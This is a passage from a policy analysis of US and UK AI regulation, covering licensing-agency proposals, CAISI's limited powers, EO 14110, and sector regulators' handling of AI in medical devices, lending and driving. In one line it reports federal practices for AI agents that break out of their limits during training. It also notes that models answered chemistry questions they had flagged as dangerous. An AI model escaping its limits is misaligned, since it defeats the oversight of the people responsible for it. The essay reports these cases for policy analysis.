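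The design would make sector regulators much stronger and let them demand a model from its developer, but it would leave frontier models mostly uncovered. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not in itself endanger access to jobs, credit or health care, so no agency could regulate the model because of that ability.

### The proposals of 2026

Arguments for a new agency have since extended beyond safety testing. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the United States has built up a regulatory debt by governing technology companies with laws that Congress wrote for other industries and purposes. They borrow the idea from software engineering, where hasty fixes make every later change harder.

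Ramzanali and Lenhart give an example from June 2026, when Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and the White House reportedly pressured OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Without a licensing agency, the government still intervened upstream, but companies had no published test to meet or settled procedure to follow.

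Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and encourage competition. They think industry self-regulation, which Google now favours for frontier models, would need the backing of such an agency. They also think rules for a few frontier developers would be incomplete, because AI depends on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that the largest technology companies control.

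Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, went further on 1 October 2026 with a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which she has not yet introduced as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would also have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and obtain federal approval. Federal inspectors could order a company to shut a system down.

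Government testing would make the agency less dependent on what companies choose to tell it, which is an improvement on the plans of 2023, but the framework is otherwise more exposed to the old objections. It doesn't define "AI company", so a start-up with ten employees and a scheduling program for dentists might need a charter. The $1 billion line is based on a company's value, which is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only companies with many users, and Guha and colleagues made a similar complaint about it, since OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. A company that needs a vote in Congress to stay in business also has a strong incentive to spend heavily on lobbying.

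Much of the framework is about corporate power. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and a chartered company couldn't operate a search engine. Google does all three. These limits have little to do with whether a bank supervisor or a new agency is better at judging AI.

### Uses and models

A Hoover Institution paper warns against treating AI regulation as a single project, because governments can regulate how people use AI much more easily than the development of more capable systems, which goes on in dozens of countries. That is a fair warning about evasion, but a country can still set conditions for the developers and data centres on its own territory.

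The distinction between uses and models also settles much of the dispute over a licensing agency. The arguments about sector knowledge, the mixture of human and automated decisions, and delayed benefits in medicine or transport mainly concern uses. They are strong arguments against the facial-recognition half of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and against charters for every AI company. The twenty-agencies argument concerns models, as do the doubts about thresholds, updates and foreign developers. Those doubts are good reasons to keep a licensing scheme narrow and to test it first, but they don't make a hospital regulator any better at examining a frontier model. Staff shortages and regulatory capture affect both kinds of regulation.

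A licensing agency would therefore probably do worse than sector regulators with most uses of AI, but it could do some things with frontier models that those regulators can't. The government could have both, as Microsoft proposed six days after Google published its white paper.

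## Can a technical centre without powers steer sector regulators?

The hub in Google's design would only inform regulators, so its advice matters only when somebody with legal power acts on it. Technical advice sometimes becomes binding this way, but that takes several separate decisions, and the hub makes only the first.

### From suggestion to obligation

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each includes outcomes an organisation should achieve. One of them, Measure 2.11, is to evaluate an AI system for fairness and bias and document the results. Because the framework is voluntary, a bank whose software decides on loan applications can skip this test at this stage without breaking any law.

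The bank's regulator then has to adopt the item. The quick way is to issue guidance telling banks that supervisors expect to see bias tests like those NIST describes. But the federal banking agencies confirmed in a 2021 rule that their supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. To bind the bank, the regulator would have to write a rule, which would need authority from Congress, a published draft, a public comment period, and a final text that could survive a lawsuit.

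Somebody then has to check that businesses comply. Bank supervisors already visit banks and read their records, so they could ask for the bias tests and, if a rule required them, order a bank to do them. Many businesses that use AI have no supervisor who visits, so even a binding rule may do little until somebody complains.

Procurement can make a technical centre's guidance binding on suppliers without a regulator. A government department can write a NIST document into its contracts, as the US Defense Department has done with NIST's Special Publication 800-171 on protecting sensitive information. A procurement rule can change how a software company builds its products for every customer, but it places no duty on a bank that buys its lending software from another company.

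Courts could also give published standards some force. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what that involves. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though carrying a radio was not yet a general custom among tug owners. A patient harmed by diagnostic software could similarly argue that the hospital should have tested it on different groups of patients, as Measure 2.11 recommends. The court might disagree, and the patient could bring the case only after being harmed.

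Legislators can give NIST's framework more weight in such disputes. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise complied with the framework.

The item about bias, Measure 2.11, also shows how easily the process can stop. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, which makes this item an obvious candidate for revision. A few months earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. A banking regulator under that order has little reason to demand tests for disparate impact.

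Even if every step succeeded, a bank could measure a large bias, document it carefully and carry on lending, because Measure 2.11 sets no limit on bias. Whether that is acceptable depends on discrimination law and on how the regulator enforces it. NIST can tell a regulator how to measure a problem, but the regulator still has to decide how much of it to tolerate.

### Is the lack of power a weakness?

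The Center for AI Policy objected that NIST can't be the hub because it "is not a regulator and doesn't want to become one". The organisation thought the stakes with advanced general-purpose AI were too high for voluntary standards. Even if Congress gave NIST regulatory powers, an agency that has spent decades writing voluntary standards might be reluctant to use them.

The usual reply is that NIST gets cooperation because it has no regulatory powers. A company that shows its regulator a dangerous flaw may be giving it evidence for a fine, but the company can show NIST the same flaw without that fear. Other agencies have a similar reason to cooperate. A banking supervisor, for example, can take technical advice from NIST without giving up any authority over banks.

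Business groups liked the idea before Google proposed it. In its *C TEC Study to Advance a More Productive Tech Economy* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted NIST to be a hub for coordination between regulators, so that they would make fewer conflicting demands, and to focus on this "rather than on authority to issue industry-specific rules". This is good evidence that companies would work with a hub that has no powers. It also suggests that they don't expect such a hub to make them do much they don't want to do.

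An adviser can influence regulators if the law requires them to answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes and other accidents but can't write safety rules. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board can also compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence. Google's proposals give the hub neither advantage. A sector regulator could leave NIST's advice unread without outsiders necessarily finding out.

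### CAISI's mandate and access

CAISI, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the part of NIST closest to the hub in Google's model. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into a centre that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation, pro-science". It got a third name in autumn 2026 because the administration now prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

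Under its present mandate, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is the main government contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, helps industry write voluntary standards and is meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

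The centre has impressive access to models for a body that can't demand it. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers could see what a model was capable of rather than how often it refused.

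This supports the argument that a lack of power encourages cooperation, though companies may have had other reasons too. CAISI belongs to the same Commerce Department that invoked export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. A developer may want to stay on good terms with a department that can cut off its sales, even if the people testing its model have no such power. A company can also stop cooperating under a voluntary agreement, and may be most tempted to when it expects an embarrassing result.

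CAISI can also produce tools that no sector regulator would be likely to build alone. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the centre. It has 600 questions about ordinary chemistry that could also help somebody make something harmful. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. These results could help a regulator with few chemists, but a developer whose model does badly has no duty to change it.

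CAISI works mostly with agencies other than the regulators in Google's design. CAISI's mandate lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Its main link to them is the TRAINS Taskforce, which NIST says had participants from more than ten agencies in May 2026. The named participants include the National Institutes of Health, a research body. The mandate doesn't mention the FDA, the banking supervisors or the road-safety regulator. CAISI may still help those regulators informally, but its formal role is as a hub for national security.

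### Money, staff and independence

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The institute puts the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for roughly 43 specialists, with nothing left for computing power.

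The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to slides from NIST (2026). The Institute for Progress puts the request at $27 million, which it considers about enough for a limited version of the centre. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Those tasks are mainly testing, monitoring and standards, so a hub that also regularly helped medical, banking and transport regulators would presumably cost more.

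Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their latest models at the time listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Since neither institute has regulatory powers, the comparison suggests that money and staff explain much of the difference in what they find, although CAISI may have found problems that the companies didn't publish.

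CAISI's place in government is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported. In November the centre still had no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials claimed in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that the administration had asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted there worried that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it prominence and money.

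A hub that can't give orders depends heavily on publishing what it finds. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. The senator, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish where possible. The ban doesn't seem to have been total, since CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. But if the hub can't publish, sector regulators without access to classified material lose most of what it could offer them, and outside experts and journalists can't point out when a regulator has ignored a warning.

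Other parts of government don't have to listen to CAISI either. According to Transformer, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department's export controls took them offline in June, but its results had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president had more. The dispute was over frontier models rather than a medical or banking rule, so it may exaggerate how often regulators would ignore the hub. Still, CAISI had little influence even though it had the relevant expertise and belonged to the department making the decision.

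In late June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST and have more authority, according to Transformer. A legal basis would protect CAISI from an unfriendly president better than its current status does. But its work would mostly stay the same, so regulators could still disregard it.

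### The 2020 instruction to plan

The US government had already tried to make agencies think about how to regulate AI. In November 2020 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-21-06, that required agencies with regulatory powers to fill in a template and publish it by May 2021. They had to list the laws that let them regulate AI, the information they collected from companies, any legal limits on collecting or sharing it, the regulatory barriers that outsiders had complained about, and any action they were planning. Google later recommended something similar, but also wanted agencies to report what they lacked.

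In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) report that by November 2022, a year and a half after the deadline, they could find these plans from five of the 41 agencies they examined, or 12%. The departments of Transportation, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Commerce, which includes NIST, had not published one. The Energy Department had published one of the five, but had written "None" in every section.

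The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, followed the instruction properly. It identified 11 laws that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, more than 32 collections of relevant information, ten barriers and four planned actions. The researchers think its plan was thorough because the department had already done a lot of work on AI, including an FDA action plan for medical devices. If they are right, the instruction worked best at a department that needed it less than the others did.

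The researchers suggest that agencies responded poorly partly because they lacked experts, staff and committed leaders. By one estimate, less than 2% of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. The budget office also issued its memorandum about 16 months late and never specified which agencies it covered. The researchers asked for a list but didn't get one, so they made their own. The true share that complied could therefore be somewhat higher than 12%, if some of the 41 agencies were never meant to write a plan. The researchers also relied on public documents, so they would have missed any plan an agency didn't publish.

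This result is discouraging for Google's design. The agencies had a template, a deadline and an order from the White House, and most still published nothing. NIST could offer only advice. But M-21-06 didn't test a technical hub, because no central team of experts helped agencies write their plans. The result may show that agencies need such help. Agencies that published nothing may still have been regulating AI, since an agency can enforce the law against a faulty product without filling in a template.

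Compliance was much better later. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford follow-up with data up to October 2024, found that 86% of the government's largest agencies had published the plans then required of them. These plans covered agencies' own use of AI, not their regulation of companies, and large agencies have more staff for such work. Even so, incompetence probably doesn't explain all the earlier non-compliance, because agencies can follow instructions about AI when the White House pushes them and it's clear who has to act. According to FedScoop, the Stanford researchers still found governance "hindered by limited transparency, resource constraints, and inconsistencies in meeting mandates".

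### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden pushed agencies much harder with Executive Order 14110, which set dozens of tasks with deadlines. One group of tasks closely followed the path from advice to obligation. The Department of Homeland Security had to turn NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. White House officials would then coordinate the agencies responsible for that infrastructure as they took steps to make suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory.

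The department published its guidelines in April 2024 and organised them around NIST's four functions. Turning NIST's framework into guidelines for infrastructure took about six months, which is fast for government. Parts of the guidelines were still to be made mandatory, and the process had not yet produced general binding requirements for infrastructure operators, when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

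The order was more cautious with independent regulators, whose leaders have traditionally had more freedom from the president. It encouraged them to consider using their powers but didn't require them to. For example, it encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the housing finance regulator to consider making the companies they oversee check their lending models for bias. This check was essentially the same as Measure 2.11, though the order didn't name it.

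The order set firmer requirements for developers. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies training very large models report to the Commerce Department. The initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their red-team tests, which were to follow NIST guidance.

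The order didn't require a company to pass the tests or get permission to release the model, so a company could comply even if it reported an alarming result. But NIST's advice on testing would have become part of a legal duty, with no sector regulator involved. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

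Executive Order 14110 shows that a hub's advice can spread quickly through government when the president orders agencies to use it. But this arrangement is fragile, because an executive order is easier to undo than a law passed by Congress. NIST's framework survived the revocation because it had never depended on the order, but the instructions that would have made other agencies act on it were revoked in a day. The order lasted less than fifteen months, so it is unclear what regulators would have done with more time.

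Voluntary advice has continued since then. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten practices for developers whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. One is to notify the government, which resembles part of the old reporting duty but is now optional.

### The British version

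The United Kingdom tried a design very close to Google's. In March 2023, two months before Google's white paper, the British government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government rejected a new AI regulator and asked existing ones to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. A central function inside government would watch for new risks, look for gaps between regulators and help them work together.

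The principles had no legal force. The government planned to see how regulators applied them and then perhaps give regulators a legal duty to pay "due regard" to them. Such a duty would have made the centre's advice harder to ignore while leaving each regulator free to decide how to respond to it. In its February 2024 consultation response, the government chose not to introduce the duty yet.

Instead it wrote to a number of regulators and asked them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. About a dozen published plans, including the regulators for medicines, financial services, communications and data protection. This went much better than M-21-06, probably in part because each regulator knew the request was meant for it. But the plans don't show how many unsafe products the regulators later stopped.

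The government also announced £10 million to help regulators develop research and practical tools for AI. At the American cost of $350,000 per specialist, that would employ about 36 people for one year across all the regulators. British salaries are lower, so the money would have gone a little further. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee considered the sum clearly insufficient. The government had earlier committed ten times as much, £100 million, to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models centrally.

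The most important evidence from Britain is the government's own admission, in its February 2024 response, that regulating AI according to context could miss significant risks from highly capable general-purpose models and leave their developers unaccountable. The government still preferred voluntary measures for the time being, but expected that binding requirements would eventually be necessary. The admission deserves a lot of weight because the government had chosen this design and had reason to defend it. It kept its sector-based approach for all other AI.

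The Labour government that took office in July 2024 said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. Two years later the AI Security Institute still had no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer, but it seemed to have more influence across government than CAISI. It contributed to regulators' work and partnered with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer advised the prime minister on AI. By November 2026 it had about eight times CAISI's annual allocation, according to ABC News, whose comparison excluded CAISI's government loan.

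Britain offers some support for Google's view that a technical centre can be useful without powers, provided that it has money, good staff and a government that wants to listen. There is better evidence that such a centre can find flaws in models than that it can change what a medical or financial regulator does. The arrangement would not transfer easily to the United States, where independent agencies and a separately elected Congress make it harder for the president to get every regulator to act on the same advice.

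## How well do sector regulators handle AI mistakes?

Google's model should work better for AI mistakes than for any other harm, because judging a mistake requires knowledge of the field where the AI is used. American regulators already have years of experience with AI in medical devices, lending and driving. They do best when a product has one purpose and one company is responsible for it. In lending, though, the government has recently given up some of its regulatory tools.

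The regulators' powers differ a good deal:

| Field | Before use | What the regulator learns afterwards | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (FDA) | Most AI devices need its permission | Manufacturers' reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | A recall |
| Credit decisions (banking and consumer regulators) | No permission needed | Examinations of lenders, and customers' complaints | Corrections, penalties and compensation |
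| Automated driving (NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator) | No federal permission needed for driving software | Companies' crash reports, and its own investigations | A recall |

### Medical devices

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. About three-quarters of the devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology, where software might mark a possible tumour on a scan.

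The FDA checks most AI medical devices less thoroughly than a new drug. In July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reported that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices then listed (96%) had come through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. This saves time for a product that closely resembles a proven one, but the new product can inherit the older one's weaknesses. IntuitionLabs mentions an audit of 691 devices that found incomplete reporting of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes. A hospital may therefore struggle to find out whether a company tested its software on patients like the hospital's own.

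Once a device is on sale, the FDA depends heavily on reports of problems, but some AI mistakes are hard to notice. If software misses a small tumour and the radiologist also reads the scan as clear, the radiologist has nothing to report. The patient may learn of the tumour a year later without suspecting the software. When the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order a recall.

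The FDA has also adapted its rules to software that changes after approval. In August 2025 it issued final guidance on plans that let one approval cover limited future updates. Its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives was still a draft when the agency put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is a much bigger gap. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses it. In 2026 the FDA asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. One idea is to assess a device's competence, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. Comments were due by 19 October. The FDA's questions are sensible, but they came almost four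 years after ChatGPT's release.

Much of the AI in a hospital is outside the FDA's authority. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that health care also uses AI for financial and administrative work, and that the FDA regulates only a subset of applications as medical devices.

### Credit decisions

A bank can start using a new lending model without asking anyone, though its supervisors may examine the model later.

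The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed this system in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most financial regulators told the auditors that their existing powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI. The law on lending applies to a loan officer with a pencil and to a computer model alike, so these regulators had not waited for a special AI law:

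- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued 17 formal demands for corrections related to AI since fiscal year 2020.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had taken six AI-related enforcement actions since 2020. One was against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees investment firms, had brought at least eight cases in 2023 and 2024, some of them over false claims about using AI.

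These are small numbers for an industry with thousands of firms. They could mean that banks make few serious mistakes with AI or that examiners find few of them. The OCC's review of seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 gives some support to both readings. GAO reports that many of the banks managed their models satisfactorily, but some had classified AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. All seven provided only limited information about how they looked for bias.

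The auditors' clearest criticism concerned credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers. Most credit unions can't afford to develop AI themselves, so they buy it, including software for loan decisions. Banking regulators can examine certain services that outside firms perform for a bank as if the bank performed them. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) has no such power over technology suppliers. If one supplier's faulty model rejected good applicants at 300 credit unions, the NCUA could question all 300 but couldn't examine the supplier.

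In 2015 GAO asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA this power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. The NCUA's chairman replied that the power also carried risks, including fewer or worse services for credit unions. That could happen, though banks have continued to find suppliers under the stricter system. GAO also found that the NCUA's guidance on managing models dated from 2016 and covered only interest-rate risk models. In March 2026 the NCUA pointed to a new web page of AI resources, but GAO did not consider it detailed enough and kept its recommendation open.

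Banking regulators have withdrawn much of the guidance that GAO described. GAO had found that their principles for managing models generally matched NIST's, but the principles dated from 2011, twelve years before NIST published its AI framework, so the match is not evidence that a hub influenced them. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. The agencies also plan to ask the public about banks' use of AI.

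The exclusion of generative AI may matter less for loans than for other banking work, at least for now. Representatives of one large bank told GAO that banks avoid generative AI in credit decisions largely because it can produce convincing falsehoods.

The CFPB has gone further. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the decision. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained that lenders using AI could not simply choose a reason from the bureau's sample form if it was not the real one. For example, a lender whose software rejected someone for their shopping habits could not say their income was too low. The bureau withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Since February 2025, it has also dismissed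 most of its enforcement actions.

Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the duty comes from the act and not from the CFPB's circulars. The circulars officially explained how existing law applies to AI, which is what Google had asked sector regulators to do in 2023. The CFPB wrote them without a hub's help, and a change of leadership was enough for it to withdraw them.

A more serious change concerns unintended bias. Shah and colleagues would call a biased lending model misaligned, but a bank supervisor would treat it as an ordinary product fault. Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's rules have stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, so unintended bias alone no longer breaks them. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for "direct evidence of intentional discrimination", according to Venable's *CFPB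 Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Software has no such intent, and a lender may not either if it never checks its software's rejection rates.

Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the OCC also removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its fair-lending examinations. Two groups of organisations have sued the CFPB over the new rule. In the first case, the parties will file arguments until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Even if the challengers win, people rejected by a biased model in the meantime may get nothing. The act protects lenders who follow the bureau's official rules in good faith, and The National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* argues that this protection should survive a ruling against the bureau.

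Banking regulators know their field and have strong powers, as Google argued. Their recent record offers little evidence about whether they understand AI, but it shows how much the hub-and-spoke model depends on what each administration wants regulators to enforce.

### Automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which don't include a driving test for software. The agency relies on finding defects later.

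To find them, NHTSA uses a standing order that requires companies to report a crash if an automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and, for instance, somebody died, somebody went to hospital or a pedestrian was hit, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, eased some of the reporting duties but kept the basic requirements, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned a rule to make it permanent. In June 2026 NHTSA's data page still said that companies must report, so the duty seems to have continued. The agency warns that several companies may report the same crash, so a simple count of reports can mislead.

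Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has tested this system more than any other firm. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software and in December recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported in November 2026 that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

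A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a crash report, so the regulator learned of the problem largely because outsiders, including the school district, were recording violations. Few other users of AI have outsiders recording their mistakes.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. One followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic, and Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, a fault for which Waymo had no remedy yet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway fault.

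California acted faster than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones, and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. The department could do this because a driverless car needs a permit from the department to operate in California. Such a permit fits Google's model, since a sector regulator issues it for one use of AI. With permits, existing regulators need not wait for a defect and then ask for a recall.

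Driving is probably the most favorable case for the hub-and-spoke model. The regulators could identify the company, the cars and the fault, and they could demand a remedy or stop the cars. It still took more than a year to get from the first investigation of the school-bus violations to asking whether the remedy had worked.

### Uses without a suitable regulator

Suppose a woman having a heart attack describes her chest pain to a general-purpose chatbot, which tells her that she probably has indigestion. Under its terms of use, the chatbot is not for medical purposes, so it probably isn't a medical device and doesn't need FDA clearance. The legal definition of a medical device depends on intended use, as does Google's category of high-risk systems.

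Even with a disclaimer, a developer that promoted its chatbot as a way to check symptoms might have to treat it as a device, because the FDA can consider how a company advertises a product. But a developer that stays silent about medicine can reach millions of patients without the FDA's permission, while a small company that sells an app only for chest pain needs it. The FDA has a reason to draw a line, since a rule covering everything that can discuss chest pain would also cover encyclopaedias. Still, this leaves the FDA with little power over the product that patients may use most, although it is the agency with the most medical knowledge.

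In June 2026 Google recommended a federal law that would close part of this gap by requiring chatbots to interrupt conversations about suicide or self-harm and direct users to crisis services. The requirement would apply whether or not the developer had intended the chatbot for mental-health care. A similar rule could cover heart attacks, but each such rule requires somebody to foresee the danger and a legislature to act on it.

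Some uses of AI have no specialised regulator. For example, a university might use software that wrongly flags students' essays as AI-written. No federal agency checks the accuracy of such software before universities buy it. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the seller had lied about its accuracy, and a student could appeal or sue, but these protections don't require anyone to find out how often the software is wrong. Google suggests that legislators fill gaps in the law, but that would help here only after enough students had complained.

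### One flaw in five sectors

GAO warned that financial firms might come to depend on the same few AI suppliers, creating single points of failure. This can also happen across sectors. A hospital, a bank and a lorry company may all buy products built on one model, and a flaw in that model could cause mistakes at all three.

Separate regulators might miss a flaw in a model that several sectors share. In an invented example, five sectors each use products built on the same model 200,000 times. The flaw harms someone in one use out of 100,000, and a regulator starts an investigation after five reports. Each regulator should then expect only two reports, too few to start an investigation, although the five together should expect ten.

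The actual number will vary by chance. For rare and independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each number. With an average of two, the probability of at least five reports is

1 − e<sup>−2</sup>(1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) ≈ 0.053,

where the terms in brackets stand for zero, one, two, three and four reports. So each regulator has about a 5% chance of starting an investigation. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.947<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%. A hub that pooled all the reports would expect ten and would have about a 97% chance of reaching five.

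This calculation assumes that people report every harm. Since many won't, it is worth seeing what happens when they report fewer:

| Share of harms reported | One sector reaches five | At least one of the five sectors does | The hub reaches five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 24% | 97% |
| Half | 0.4% | 2% | 56% |
| One in five | Less than 0.01% | 0.03% | 5% |

Pooling helps in every row, but it can't replace reports that nobody files.

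The other assumptions matter too. If the harms are not independent, they may cluster in one sector, whose regulator could then notice them without a hub. A flaw in how the model reads dates, for instance, might mainly affect hospitals. Another assumption is that the hub has the same threshold as each regulator, even though it watches five times as many uses. A hub that waited for 25 reports would almost never investigate. A threshold of five would be reasonable only if the hub could tell that the reports concerned the same flaw, and a low threshold would also lead it to investigate more coincidences.

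To connect the reports, the hub would need to know which model each product used. A doctor who reports a faulty device may know its brand name but not the model inside it. Bank examiners' findings are usually confidential, so the hub would need permission to see them. Somebody would have to require all the regulators to collect and share this information.

Google's proposals of 2023 and 2024 don't do that. In those proposals, information flows from the hub, NIST, to the regulators, and NIST has no power to require the regulators to report back. NTIA's idea of a national registry of AI incidents came closer. In June 2026 Google proposed incident reporting for frontier AI, but not for widely deployed products such as those in the example.

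The model's developer might notice the pattern first, because customers in all five sectors can complain to it. A careful developer would then fix the flaw for everyone at once, faster than any regulator could. But this only works if customers recognise the fault and the developer takes ten complaints among a million uses seriously.

### Harms without a single violation

The design also works poorly for harms that build up slowly. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gregory Gondwe (2026) argues that most existing laws depend on identifying a specific act, a clearly injured person and a responsible institution. With AI, the harm may come from many small decisions and several companies' products, so no single decision clearly breaks the law. By the time anyone sees the pattern, an institution may already depend on the technology.

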